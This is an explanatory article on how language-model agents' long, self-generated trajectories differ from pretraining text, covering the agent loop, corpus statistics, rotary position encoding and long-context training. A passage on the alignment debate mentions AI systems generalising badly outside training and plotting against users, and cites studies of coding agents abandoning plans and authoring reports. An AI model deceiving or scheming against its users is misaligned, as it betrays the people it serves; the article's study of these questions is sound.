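# Long contexts and agent trajectories: how far language-model agents' inputs differ from their training text

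## What an agent reads at each step, and three ways it can be new

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps and uses a language model, a neural network that predicts text, to choose each step. The model receives a task, such as fixing a software bug. It requests an action, such as running a command, receives the result, and repeats this until it has an answer. All its information about the task is in one growing text, which contains the instructions, its earlier actions and their results. On a long task, this text can cover thousands of steps. Language models learn most of what they can do from web pages, books and code, but few web pages look like an agent's text. AI safety researchers disagree about how far the agent's text differs from the training text and whether the difference harms the model's behavior.

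### Prediction and the stages of training

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Given the tokens x_1 to x_(t-1), it computes a probability for every possible next token x_t, written p(x_t | x_1, ..., x_(t-1)). To produce text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The tokens that the model can read when it makes a prediction are its context, and the maximum number of tokens the context can hold is its context window.

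Developers set the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, in several stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model predicts each next token in a vast body of documents, and after each batch a procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. Mid-training continues with selected data, such as long documents. Post-training turns the model into an assistant or agent, partly by training it to imitate good examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that receives a high score. After that the weights normally stay fixed, so only the context changes during an agent's run.

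Developers long left agent behavior to post-training, but *TrajLong* (2026) converts recorded agent runs into mid-training exercises and reports gains on tests of both long reading and agent work. Text that is rare in pretraining can therefore be common in later stages of the same model's training, so a claim that some input is "new to the model" should specify the stage.

### The agent loop

The software around the model is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness that OpenAI built for its programming agent, Codex. The harness sends the model a text, and the model responds with either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command or search the web. The harness executes the request, appends the output to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. This cycle may repeat hundreds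 of times before the user gets a message.

An agent's input contains a good deal of text before the user's first message. In Codex, this includes a system message, machine-readable definitions of the available tools, model-specific instructions, a description of the folders the agent may write to, and the folder it is working in. Each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it.

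Bolin stresses that each new text begins with an exact copy of the old one. Keeping the copy exact lets the provider reuse the computation it has already done on that part. If the working folder changes partway through, Codex keeps the earlier statement where possible and appends a message giving the new folder. The context then contains both outdated and current statements, and the model has to infer which still apply.

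Some notation helps. Let q stand for the instructions and the request, a_t for the model's action at step t, and o_t for the observation, meaning the result that came back. The history after t steps is

h_t = (a_1, o_1, ..., a_t, o_t).

*daVinci-Dev* (2026), a paper on training programming agents, describes each new action as a draw from π(a | h_(t-1), q), where π is the model's probability distribution over actions. The model generates the action by next-token prediction, continuing until the action is complete. The observation o_t then depends on the action and on the state of the files the agent is working on. A trajectory is the ordered record of a whole run.

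The record grows quickly. If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and adds 500 at each step, then at the thousandth step the model reads about 510,000 tokens to write perhaps a hundred. The context window has to hold both input and output, so long runs eventually hit the limit. Codex avoids this by compaction, which replaces older context with a shorter version once the token count passes a threshold.

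### A short run, line by line

The following run is invented, and much shorter than a real one. An agent has to correct a billing program.

| Line | What the record gains | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions: stay inside the project folder, run the tests before finishing | the agent's developer (part of q) |
| 2 | Description of a tool that runs shell commands and returns their output | the agent's developer (part of q) |
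| 3 | A request to correct invoices that come out too high when a discount applies | the user (part of q) |
| 4 | A call to run `pytest tests/test_invoice.py` | the model (a_1) |
| 5 | `ERROR: file or directory not found: tests/test_invoice.py` | the test program (o_1) |
| 6 | A remark that the tests must be elsewhere, and a call to run `find . -name "test_invoice.py"` | the model (a_2) |
| 7 | `./billing/tests/test_invoice.py` | the search program (o_2) |
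| 8 | A call to run `pytest billing/tests/test_invoice.py` | the model (a_3) |

Lines 1 to 3 don't give the location of the tests, so in line 4 the model guesses the place where such files usually are. No human wrote line 5, and it exists only because of line 4. A better guess would have changed the record from there on. Line 6 makes sense only as a response to the error. When the model writes the retry in line 8, it reads lines 1 to 7 from the start, and they contain the wrong location twice and the right one once. This does no harm here, but the model will read the mistake again at every later step until the harness removes it.

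Taken singly, the lines are commonplace. Programming forums are full of error messages like line 5, and any manual has commands like line 8.

### The argument from breadth

Whether such a record should count as unfamiliar matters because of a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection shaped human desires in surroundings where a desire for sex was enough to produce children. Then people invented contraception, which revealed that they had never wanted descendants for their own sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to end humanity, takes this as a warning about any system that leaves the conditions that formed it. According to the argument from breadth, language models do not leave those conditions, because pretraining covers so much of what people have written that a deployed model seldom receives a truly new input, so nothing in its deployment corresponds to the human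 move from ancestral to modern surroundings.

*Statistical distribution is all you need*, an undated essay, states the premise of this argument most plainly: training on the full breadth of the internet "covers the broadest possible distribution." The evolutionary half of the argument comes from Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) attributes the breadth of human ability to culture, through which each generation passed on a wider stock of what he calls training data, rather than to a small change in the brain. He writes that evolution therefore gives no grounds to expect "sudden jumps in generality without corresponding extensions of the training data." In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope adds another difference between evolution and model training: ancestral humans had no concept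 of genetic fitness for selection to work on, whereas human values appear directly in a model's training text.

Pope's claims are narrower than the argument from breadth, and one of them can be used against it. If abilities follow the training data, they should be weak on inputs that the data hardly cover. Someone who accepts Pope's account of human generality still has to find out whether the data cover agent trajectories.

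On the other side, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for the warning in a 2025 book. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrased their premise as the claim that knowing how training formed a mind tells you "little about what it will want outside of that selection or training context." This claim about wants has force only if deployment falls outside the training context, which the argument from breadth denies. A more direct challenge comes from engineers with no stake in the evolution debate. *daVinci-Dev* takes the example of a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared program. The public record shows which files a developer changed, but mostly not how the developer found them, what they read before editing, or which failed tests made them try again. The paper says that "Training on such static snapshots—even at massive scale—leaves models unprepared"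 for interactive work. One should discount this a little, because the paper also offers a training recipe for the problem it describes and deals only with programming, but it does identify information that more of the same data would not supply.

Other exchanges in the debate help less with this question. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Pope's grounds for dropping evolution as evidence would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. He may be right, but anyone can inspect an agent's context directly, without relying on an analogy to human evolution. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* reaches an optimistic conclusion but gives up the breadth premise. It observes that people use AI systems every day in situations that "never appeared in their training data," and that users rarely if ever catch the systems plotting against them. Because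 this argument relies on good behavior on new inputs, showing that agent trajectories are new would not refute it.

### What "new" can mean

An agent's exact record never appeared in the model's training data, but the same is true of almost any new text, so we can't infer from this whether the model can handle it. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Suppose a model gives the actual next token of ordinary prose a probability of one in four on (geometric) average. A particular passage of 100 tokens then has a probability of 4^(-100), or about 10^(-60). A training corpus of ten trillion tokens has roughly 10^13 places where the passage could begin, so the expected number of chance copies is around 10^(-47). Apart from quotations and boilerplate, then, every paragraph in tomorrow's newspaper is absent from the training data,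 yet models read newspapers well.

An input is off-distribution, in the useful sense, if the training data made that kind of input very improbable, so the model was never directly trained to continue it well. This is a matter of degree. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, by a former neural-network researcher, calls the standard division into data like the training set and data unlike it "too broad," and raises the question of how far outside the training set a given input lies. For agent trajectories, the kind of difference matters too, because they can differ from web text in at least three ways that vary independently.

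An agent's input can be new in its length. A record of half a million tokens is longer than nearly any web page, so the model has to connect items across distances it rarely had to handle in training. A very long novel would also be new in this way, but not in the other two.

An input can also be new in how it combines its parts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most tests of long reading give a model long documents and a single question, which usually calls for a short answer. An agent's context mixes documents with tool results and the model's own earlier decisions, and the agent has to plan and make further tool calls. The paper concludes that scores on the older tests do not directly reflect behavior in agent work. Even a short trajectory can be new in this way. The eight lines above combine a company's standing rules, a customer's complaint and a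 test program's output in one text.

The way material is combined in an input can affect a model's performance even when the input's length stays about the same. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on records of a guessing game in which an agent narrows down a hidden item by its attributes. In one version, the search tool returned only the items that matched every attribute asked about, so it took hundreds of short rounds to reach a given length. In the other, the tool returned a full list for each attribute, so fewer, denser rounds reached about the same length. Models often did better with the dense version when the question concerned the game's feedback, which they had to follow over fewer rounds, and better with the short rounds when the answer was inside the tool output. Token count alone cannot explain that reversal, or the drop in scores when codes such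 as `Item_84` replaced the game's familiar Pokémon names. On the task of combining all the clues, GPT-4.1 had scored roughly 30 to 40 percent at the shorter lengths, but with the codes nearly every model fell close to zero. The models date from 2025, and their scores will have become outdated sooner than the differences between conditions.

The third way a record can be new is in its origin, which this experiment does not test. A rule-based simulation generated the records, and each model answered questions about a run it had not carried out. In real use, the model has written much of what it reads. A poor prediction becomes part of that text, as line 4 did, and changes which observations arrive afterwards. In pretraining, a poor prediction has no effect on the passage, which someone else has already written. Developers can supply length and combination in advance by collecting longer or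 more varied documents. Origin is harder to supply because the distribution of h_t depends on π itself, so changing the weights also changes the typical record. A corpus that developers gather before a model exists can contain the runs of earlier models, perhaps quite similar ones, but not the model's own runs.

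## Web text that resembles an agent's record

Length is the easiest of the three differences to check, because people who build training corpora already count tokens. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NExtLong*, sampled 8 million documents from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and found that 0.81 percent of them exceeded 8,192 tokens. The *daVinci-Dev* corpus includes about 74,000 recorded programming runs totaling 3.1 billion tokens, or about 42,000 tokens per run, even though it excludes runs above 128,000 tokens. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, reports a median of 388 tokens for documents in FineWeb, the general web corpus from which FineWeb-Edu comes. The first measurement of that median left no usable records, but a repeat agreed with it. The average *daVinci-Dev* run is therefore about a hundred times as long as the median FineWeb document.

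### Where the long documents are

Long documents make up a larger share of web text than of web documents, because each one contains more tokens. *DataSculpt* (Lu, Nie and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 886 tokens for English web pages. If FineWeb-Edu's pages average about the same, the 0.81 percent that exceed 8,192 tokens hold at least 7 percent of its text (0.0081 × 8,192 / 886). The choice of unit may also explain why published figures differ. *DataSculpt* reports that under 1 percent of web documents exceed 4,000 tokens, while *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (Fu, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives about 30 percent for SlimPajama, a mixed corpus that is 82 percent web pages. The 30 percent figure is hard to believe unless it is a share of the text.

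Most of the very long documents come from a few sources. In the collection that Lu and colleagues examined, English books average 216,969 tokens, English academic papers 20,555 and code files 2,578. Some code files are much longer than average. In *LADM*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) count 54,844 GitHub documents above 32,000 tokens in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public corpus. Books make up a shrinking share of open corpora. Freeburg puts their share at about 15 percent of the Pile in 2020, 4.5 percent of the training mixture for Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023 and 0.2 percent of a corpus named Dolma in 2024. Dolma's successor has no book source. Companies that keep their mixtures secret may have made other choices.

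### Packing

Training software feeds a model sequences of a fixed length. To fill each sequence, it joins documents end to end and cuts off whatever runs over, a method called packing. Fu and colleagues packed their sequences to 80,000 tokens "regardless of the document boundary," and describe this as common practice. At 886 tokens a page, such a sequence holds about 90 web pages. When the model predicts the words of the ninetieth page, its context contains 89 unrelated pages, and it predicts best by ignoring nearly all of them.

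A long training window therefore often contains several short documents joined end to end. Packing text into shorter windows also splits up long documents. *Moby-Dick* is about 283,000 tokens long, so a window of 8,192 tokens, which Freeburg describes as still the usual size in pretraining, splits it into 35 fragments. A model trained this way never has the beginning of the book in its context when it processes the end.

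Chen and colleagues measured how packing short samples together in training affects a model's retrieval from long text. They trained four copies of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on sequences of 32,000 tokens. Three copies were trained on sequences made of eight, four or two shorter samples, and the fourth on single documents that were long enough on their own. They then hid a sentence in irrelevant text and asked each copy to retrieve it. With 4,000 tokens of text, every copy succeeded every time. With 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 30 percent after training on eight-piece sequences, 43 percent on four-piece, 70 percent on two-piece and 100 percent on whole documents. Scores at the lengths in between were erratic (the whole-document copy managed only 60 percent at 16,000 tokens), so the overall trend is more reliable than any single number.

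Training on packed sequences still improves a model's ability to read long texts. Gao and colleagues took Llama 3 8B, which could originally read about 8,000 tokens, adjusted how it encodes position, and continued its training on 128,000-token sequences of randomly joined short documents. Its average score on tests of long reading rose from 13 to 53 out of 100. Their own method cuts a document into chunks and separates them with similar but distracting passages, which the model must look past to connect the chunks. With the same amount of training, this method raised the score to 63. Apparently a model can learn to work over long distances from unrelated pages, but it learns more when something far back matters to what it is predicting. Agents' records usually contain such long-range connections, since a rule in the first line still applies 900 lines later.

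### Five kinds of text that come close

A short document can still resemble a trajectory in other ways. It may contain people taking turns, commands alternating with outputs, or an error that leads to another attempt. The table compares five kinds of web text on these features and on whether a single goal runs through the whole document.

| Kind of text | Turns | Commands with outputs | Errors and retries | One goal throughout |
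|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Yes, among many speakers | Suggested commands, few outputs | Mostly as brief reports | No |
| Forum or issue thread | Yes, over hours or days | Excerpts | Yes, spread over several people | Usually |
| Pasted terminal session | Command, then output | Yes, word for word | Some errors, few retries | Yes, but briefly |
| Notebook | Code, then output | Yes | Few survive editing | Usually |
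| Text-game transcript | Player, then game | Yes, in the game's own language | Yes, unless it records a polished solution | Yes, often for hundreds of turns |

Issue threads are pages where users report faults in a program and its maintainers respond. Their content is close to that of an agent's run. Someone describes a failure, a maintainer asks for the error message, the user tries a suggested change and reports that it didn't help, and eventually someone links to a correction. But the thread omits most of the work, such as the afternoon a maintainer spent reading code before writing "fixed in the latest version".

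A pasted terminal session looks the most like the middle of a programming agent's context, down to the error messages. But people paste only the part that serves their purpose. Tutorials show the commands that worked, and bug reports stop at the error because the person doesn't yet know what to do about it. Both leave out the work between the error and the solution, where an agent spends much of its time.

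Notebooks are files in which data analysts keep code, its output and comments together. The comments often explain the next piece of code, much as an agent remarks on its next action. However, when an analyst corrects failing code and runs it again, the new output replaces the old, so a notebook that took many attempts can look as if everything worked the first time.

Transcripts of text games are probably the closest structural match to an agent's record. The player types a command such as `open mailbox`, the program describes the result, and the player uses that description to decide what to do next. A single player pursues a single goal, the program rejects wrong commands, and an early mistake can close off options much later. But the transcripts usually give no reasons for the player's moves, and they deal with lamps and locked doors rather than the files and web pages an agent works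 with. The amount of such text is hard to estimate because the breakdowns by source that Chen and colleagues and Lu and colleagues give have no separate entries for game transcripts, terminal sessions or notebooks.

Parliamentary records are like an agent's record in that they are long and divided into turns. The median sitting of the UK parliament is 45,251 tokens in Freeburg's measurements, about as long as the average run in *daVinci-Dev*. Speakers also refer back to what others said hours before. But they don't run commands and read the output, as an agent does.

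### What a model could learn from Ubuntu's chat logs

The same problem arises with Ubuntu IRC logs, which are much closer to computer work. Volunteers have long used IRC (Internet Relay Chat), an old system of text channels, to help people with Ubuntu, a free operating system. Chen and colleagues list 4,607 Ubuntu IRC logs among the Pile's documents above 32,000 tokens. These logs average 84,491 tokens, more than any other source on the list, including books at 80,471. They total about 389 million tokens, or 1.6 percent of the roughly 25 billion tokens in the Pile's long documents.

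Chen and colleagues print part of one log, from the channel #ubuntu-my in April 2011. The excerpt has about fifteen messages over four days. Someone says hello on the 25th, someone else remarks the next day that few people seem to be around, and two users wish each other good evening on the 28th. The researchers choose training documents by scoring how strongly a small model's attention connects each document's passages to text much further back. This log scored 0.139, compared with 0.635 for a mathematics paper and 0.127 for a Wikipedia list of minor planets. They picked it as an example of a low score, so busier channels may well score higher.

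In a busier channel, a user might write that their wireless card has stopped working. Forty lines later, after messages about printers and a football match, a volunteer suggests `lspci`, a command that lists a computer's hardware. The user runs it and posts a link to the output on a separate site. The volunteer names a driver to install, and the user leaves without saying whether it worked.

To predict the volunteer's suggestion, a model has to pick one question out of several overlapping conversations. This is useful practice for agent work, where the relevant line may be among thousands of lines of tool output. But the log doesn't include the command's output or show whether the repair worked, so the model gets little practice at adjusting an action based on its result. It also gets little practice at keeping track of a goal, because the log is long only because the channel stayed open,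 not because a task is unfinished as in an agent's record. What people write on the fourth day hardly depends on what they wrote on the first, and the last few dozen lines are enough to predict most of what comes next.

### What finished work leaves out

Another gap in web text is more about content than form. *daVinci-Dev* argues that the public record of a merged change (one that a project has accepted) mostly omits the work behind it. The paper adds that even data that keep the steps in order typically show only a successful end state, without the errors along the way.

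The paper's attempt to turn pull requests back into something like trajectories gives an idea of how much information pull requests lack. For each merged request, the researchers collected the original problem report, the relevant files and the successive edits. They had no record of which files the programmer had read, so they used the files the programmer had changed. Someone who opened ten files and edited two therefore appears to have gone straight to the right two. Many edits came with notes as terse as "fix" or "update," so the researchers had a language model write fuller ones. The reconstructions are also fairly short. Over 90 percent of the Python requests fit into 32,000 tokens, even with the complete text of the changed files.

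The argument is convincing about files and merged changes, but the paper's claim that finished artifacts "bear no resemblance" to interactive work is too strong. Reviewers ask for corrections in public, project histories contain changes that someone later undid, and many forum posts describe failures. One of the paper's own two sets of pull requests includes comments and reviews. But a failure, the reasoning about it and the next attempt rarely appear on the web in one continuous text.

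Longer documents don't help much here. Many of the longest are books and papers, which are also among the most heavily edited, and their writers have deleted the failed drafts. Training on more of them would give a model more practice at connecting distant passages, but hardly any at recovering from its mistakes.

### Agent transcripts on the web

People wrote the web text described so far for one another, but they have since begun to publish agents' records too. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 14,789 sessions from 1,441 GitHub repositories, the earliest from September 2024, which a tool named SpecStory had exported as ordinary text files. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 more sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*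 (2026) analyzes an earlier release of the SWE-chat dataset, about a third the size, whose 5,851 sessions averaged about 460 turns each, counting every logged message, tool call and result.

These transcripts contain much of what the merged record leaves out. In SWE-chat, users correct the agent, report a failure or interrupt it in about half of all turns. Only 59 percent of the code that agents write ends up in the version the user saves to the project. A collection of only the saved versions would omit the other 41 percent and the reasons for dropping it.

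Several organizations want future models to be trained on this material. In April 2026, Hugging Face's *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026) announced that the company's site, which hosts models and datasets, would accept session files directly from three programming agents, and named training data as one use. Trace Commons' *An open commons for code agent traces* asks developers to donate their sessions to "keep the next coding models open." SWE-chat's license poses little obstacle, since it lets others build new databases from the data if they give credit, as *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) points out.

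None of these publications traces such a transcript into a pretraining corpus, though some probably get in. SpecStory's exports sit in a folder among a project's other files, where a crawler could pick them up like any other document. The logging tool behind SWE-chat keeps its transcripts on a separate branch, a parallel version of the repository, which a crawler that copies only the main version would miss. Filters for quality or file type may remove others. A corpus assembled before September 2024 can't contain any of the SpecStory sessions, or any of SWE-chat's, which are more recent.

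The two collections hold about 33,000 sessions. At 42,000 tokens each, the average in *daVinci-Dev*, they would come to about 1.4 billion tokens. That is more than three times the volume of the long Ubuntu logs, but even if every session were included, they would make up only about 0.01 percent of a training run of 11.8 trillion tokens. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of several, because sessions with human users may be longer than automated runs.

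Agent records enter training in bulk when developers produce them on purpose. For *No Second Run* (2026), the research groups SII and Xinxu AI trained a model with 30 billion weights from scratch. They had agents work on 220,000 programming tasks under nine harnesses, which yielded more than 100 billion tokens of trajectories. Agent material made up 134 billion tokens, or 1.1 percent, of the training data. The developers used it in the long-context stage of what they call pretraining, a late stage that others would count as mid-training.

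For newer models, a programming agent's context resembles at least some documents in the model's training text. This is much less true of older models, and it may not be true of newer ones outside programming, where public records are more limited. *Plans They Abandon* considered GUI-Odyssey, a collection of recorded screen navigation, as one possible comparison outside programming. Each step in it consists of an action type and screen coordinates, with no explanation from the agent of what it was trying to do.

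## How transformers handle sequences longer than those they trained on

How well a model copes with the length of an agent's record depends on how it connects distant tokens. Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that relate each token to the ones before it through an operation called attention. For every token, attention computes three vectors (lists of numbers), known as the query, the key and the value. The token at position m compares its query q_m with the key k_n of each token it can read. In the notation of *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026), where d is the length of these vectors, the weight that token m gives to token n is

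a_(m,n) = exp(q_m · k_n / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_m · k_j / √d).

The sum runs over all tokens that m can attend to. The model then multiplies each of those tokens' values by its weight, adds up the products, and passes the result on.

Attention weights add up to one, so each added token reduces the weight on the others. Suppose one relevant token has a score (the quantity inside the exponential) of s and N irrelevant ones have a score of zero. The relevant token gets half of the total weight when exp(s) = N, which means a score of 6.9 for a thousand irrelevant tokens and 13.8 for a million. The relevant token therefore needs a higher score in a longer context to keep the same weight, even if nothing else changes.

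### Position as an angle

The attention formula does not depend on the order of the tokens. If a later token attends to "apply the discount before the tax", a single attention step gives the same result as it would for "apply the tax before the discount". A network with many layers can recover some of the order because each token attends only to earlier ones, but mainstream models encode position explicitly.

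The Llama and Qwen families of models do this with rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE splits each query and key into d/2 pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. For a token at position m, it rotates pair i around the origin by the angle

m × base^(-2i/d), for i = 0, 1, ..., d/2 − 1,

where the base is a constant, typically 10,000 in early models. The query turns by an angle proportional to m and the key by one proportional to n. Their product depends only on the difference between the angles, so position affects the weight only through the distance m − n.

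With d = 128 and a base of 10,000, the fastest pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token and completes a circle in just over six tokens. The slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens. If the model trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, the slowest pair never turned by more than 54 degrees in training. At a distance of 100,000 tokens, it turns through almost two full circles.

*Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives a formula for how many pairs complete a circle during training. In this example, 50 of the 64 do. At longer distances, those 50 repeat angles the model has already handled, while the other 14 reach new ones. Those 14 slower pairs are also the best suited to telling far from near, because a pair that has gone round many times has the same angle at many distances.

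Training never corrected the model's response to the new angles, so its scores at those angles can be badly wrong. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two models, Logos and Praxis, trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Within that length, they gave the actual next token a geometric mean probability of about one in five. Near the end of 131,072-token documents, that mean was about one in 300.

A similar collapse probably explains why the Llama 3 8B model that Gao and colleagues extended started with a low score on RULER, a set of synthetic tests of long reading. Before the extension, the model averaged 17.8 out of 100 over five lengths from 8K to 128K tokens (K means 1,024). It had trained on only one of those lengths, 8K. A model that scored 89 at 8K and zero at the other four lengths would get the same average.

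### Stretching the scale

Position interpolation avoids unseen angles by shrinking the positions. To extend a model from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, the software divides every position by 16, so position 100,000 becomes 6,250, which is within the trained range. But adjacent tokens are then a sixteenth of a position apart, and the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions turns by 3.6 degrees between them instead of 57. The model learned to determine word order from the larger steps, so it needs further training to adjust to the smaller ones.

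YaRN, a later variant, treats the pairs differently according to their speed. It leaves the fast ones alone because they already cover the whole circle, and shrinks the positions fully for the slow ones and partly for those in between. Liu and colleagues report that a model using it reached 128K after training at 64K. Another common method is to raise the base, which leaves the fastest pair unchanged and slows the slowest the most. Gao and colleagues raised it from 500,000 to 200 million. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) raises the base only in the layers that read the whole context. The other layers read only the last 4,096 tokens, so they never handle longer distances and keep a base of 10,000.

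ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens, instead of using rotation. A longer text therefore produces larger penalties but no unfamiliar angles. However, distant tokens receive less weight. With a penalty of 1/256 per token, the score of a token 10,000 positions back falls by 39, which multiplies its weight by e^(-39), or practically zero. Such a model can continue a long text fluently while the text's opening has practically no influence on that attention step.

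### Extension training

Developers usually rescale the model's position encoding and train it further on long sequences. They do this late in training because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. A 128K-token sequence has 256 times as many token pairs as an 8K-token sequence, or 16 times as many per token.

Meta's Llama 3 405B, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), is a well-documented early case. Its training started with sequences of 4,096 tokens and switched to 8,192 after 252 million tokens. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts this general training stage at 15 trillion tokens. Meta then raised the context window to 128K tokens in six steps, using about 800 billion training tokens, or 5 percent of the total for both stages. Before each increase, the developers checked that scores on short-context tests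 had fully recovered and that the model could perfectly retrieve a "needle", a sentence hidden in a long text. In post-training, only 0.11 percent of the examples the model learned to imitate were in the long-context category, but they averaged 38,000 tokens and made up about 5 percent of the text.

Fu and colleagues think far less extension training is enough. They believe a model learns to use information at any position during ordinary pretraining, and that a little training on long text extends this ability to greater distances. They trained Llama 2 7B on 5 billion more tokens in sequences of 80K, which took five days on eight processors. The model then scored 88 percent on needle retrieval at lengths up to 128K, well beyond the length of its training sequences. The results for Logos and Praxis partly fit this account. Praxis's score on needle retrieval at 128K rose from 18 percent to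 68 percent after 6 billion tokens, and another 12 billion brought no improvement. But it still missed about a third of the needles, and retrieving one sentence is among the easiest long-context tasks.

The choice of documents matters as well as the amount. Long documents come mostly from books and code, so adding more of them changes the mix of subjects in the training data. Fu and colleagues found that extra training on books made predictions worse on code, and vice versa. They recommend repeating long documents within each source while keeping the proportions between sources the same. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on about 194 billion tokens at a context length of 64K, followed by a second stage to restore skills in mathematics, code and reasoning that the first could weaken.

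Recent training recipes therefore include a good deal of short text, though the share varies. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the models trained on more than 35 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096 tokens before an extension stage that used hundreds of billions of tokens at 32K. Three quarters of the tokens in the extension stage came from texts of at least 16K. The last stage in *ZGCM-1* (2026) used a 256K window and about 181 billion tokens, but 71 percent of those tokens were in sequences of 16K or less and only 17 percent were in sequences above 64K.

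Suitable training text is harder to find for sequences of a million tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) drew about 73 percent of its long-context pool from example answers prepared for post-training, most of them between 8K and 64K tokens long. The general web pages supplied no documents in the 256K range. The model trained on about 101 billion tokens in million-token sequences, until more training stopped lowering its prediction error. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which extended the window from 8K to 256K, the developers inserted questions and answers into long documents so that the model had to use distant material.

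Mid-training on agent-oriented data can partly prepare a model for longer inputs, but in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) it did not replace ordinary extension training. A model with an 8K window received 100 billion tokens of agent-oriented mid-training at 256K. Up to 128K, it scored within about five RULER points of a version that had gone through ordinary extension training, but at 256K it was 14 points behind. When the developers then ran the ordinary extension stage, the model overtook that version at every length from 64K to 256K.

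### Rare distances inside the window

A model trained with a 128K-token window may still get little training on tokens that are 128K apart. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, point out that a sequence of L tokens contains only L − i pairs of tokens at distance i. In a sequence of 2,048 tokens, 2,047 pairs are neighbors and only one pair is 2,047 apart. Even if every document filled the window, distances of 1,536 and above would make up only about 6 percent of the pairs. Many documents are shorter, which lowers the share further. An and colleagues measured less than 5 percent in SlimPajama, the mixed corpus that Fu and colleagues also used.

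Packing several documents into one sequence fills the context window, but the extra token pairs connect unrelated pages. Some developers, including those of Apertus 1.5 and Instella-MoE, block attention between packed documents. When a sequence of 90 web pages is packed this way, the model gets no practice attending across distances longer than a page.

To test whether this scarcity affects performance, An and colleagues trained two models of 1.3 billion weights from scratch, one with a window of 2K and one with 4K. They hid four six-digit numbers in a text and lengthened it until the model could no longer find two of them. The 4K model could handle about 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the 2K model needed around a trillion to reach the same length. But when each model first managed 1,280 tokens, that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in its training.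 How often a distance had occurred predicted success better than the size of the window did. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a theoretical version of this argument, in which training can change attention to a position at most in proportion to how often that position contributes to the training signal.

Two small models can't establish the cause, because the number of encounters rises along with everything else the model learns. The same researchers got better evidence from an intervention called STRING, which replaces rare distances with common ones while the model is reading, without changing its weights. For the last token in a nine-token text, the true distances to the tokens are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. If 6 and above are too rare, STRING first renumbers them as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0. It then adds a small constant to the first six, so that the model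 doesn't confuse distant tokens with close neighbors. STRING raised the scores of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B by more than 10 points on long-reading tests. Evidently, the models already had some ability to use the distant text, but the rarely trained distances had limited it.

This matters for agents because their standing instructions are at the beginning of the context. When the model chooses its next action, those instructions are the most distant text, and training includes the fewest examples of such long distances.

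In *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used 5 billion tokens of training to extend the context window of a model that reads images and text from 32K to 128K. Training on a balanced range of lengths worked better than concentrating examples near 128K, and the resulting model also performed well at 256K and 512K without further training. The training task also made a large difference. Training on questions that required facts from several pages raised the average score on questions about long documents from 51 to 57 percent, whereas training the model to transcribe whole documents lowered it to 33 percent. Some of that drop came from the transcription model's weaker instruction-following, and further training on instructions more than reversed it. The model read page images, so the results may not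 fully apply to text, but they suggest that practice at finding information transfers to distances the model has seldom encountered.

### Accepting a long input and using it

A model can accept a long input and predict the next words well while making little use of most of the input. Liu and colleagues call it weak extrapolation when a model's predictions stay good as the text grows, and strong extrapolation when the model can still do real tasks with the text. Their example of weak extrapolation is StreamingLLM, which keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones and drops those in between. Recent text is usually enough to predict the next word, so dropping the middle barely worsens predictions on average. But if an agent found a file's location at step 40 and that step has been dropped, the agent can no longer look up the location.

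After extension training, a model can likewise predict the next token well in long documents but do poorly on tasks that require using them. Praxis gave the actual next token at the end of 128K documents a probability of about one in five, as good as in short text, but its score on the long-context benchmark RULER fell from 77 percent at 4K to 58 percent at 32K and 39 percent at 128K. Fu and colleagues also found that two training mixtures could produce nearly the same prediction error but very different retrieval performance.

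Researchers have made tests of how well models use long inputs harder over time. The 2023 needle test required models to find a single sentence. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 paper by Nelson Liu and others, showed that success also depended on where the relevant passage was, and that models of the time did worst when it was in the middle. But when An and colleagues tested 13 open models, most failures involved needles in the first third of the text. RULER, also from 2024, added tasks that require collecting several items or combining them. By its measure, Llama 3.1 70B had an effective length of 64K, half its advertised window, and most open models did worse.

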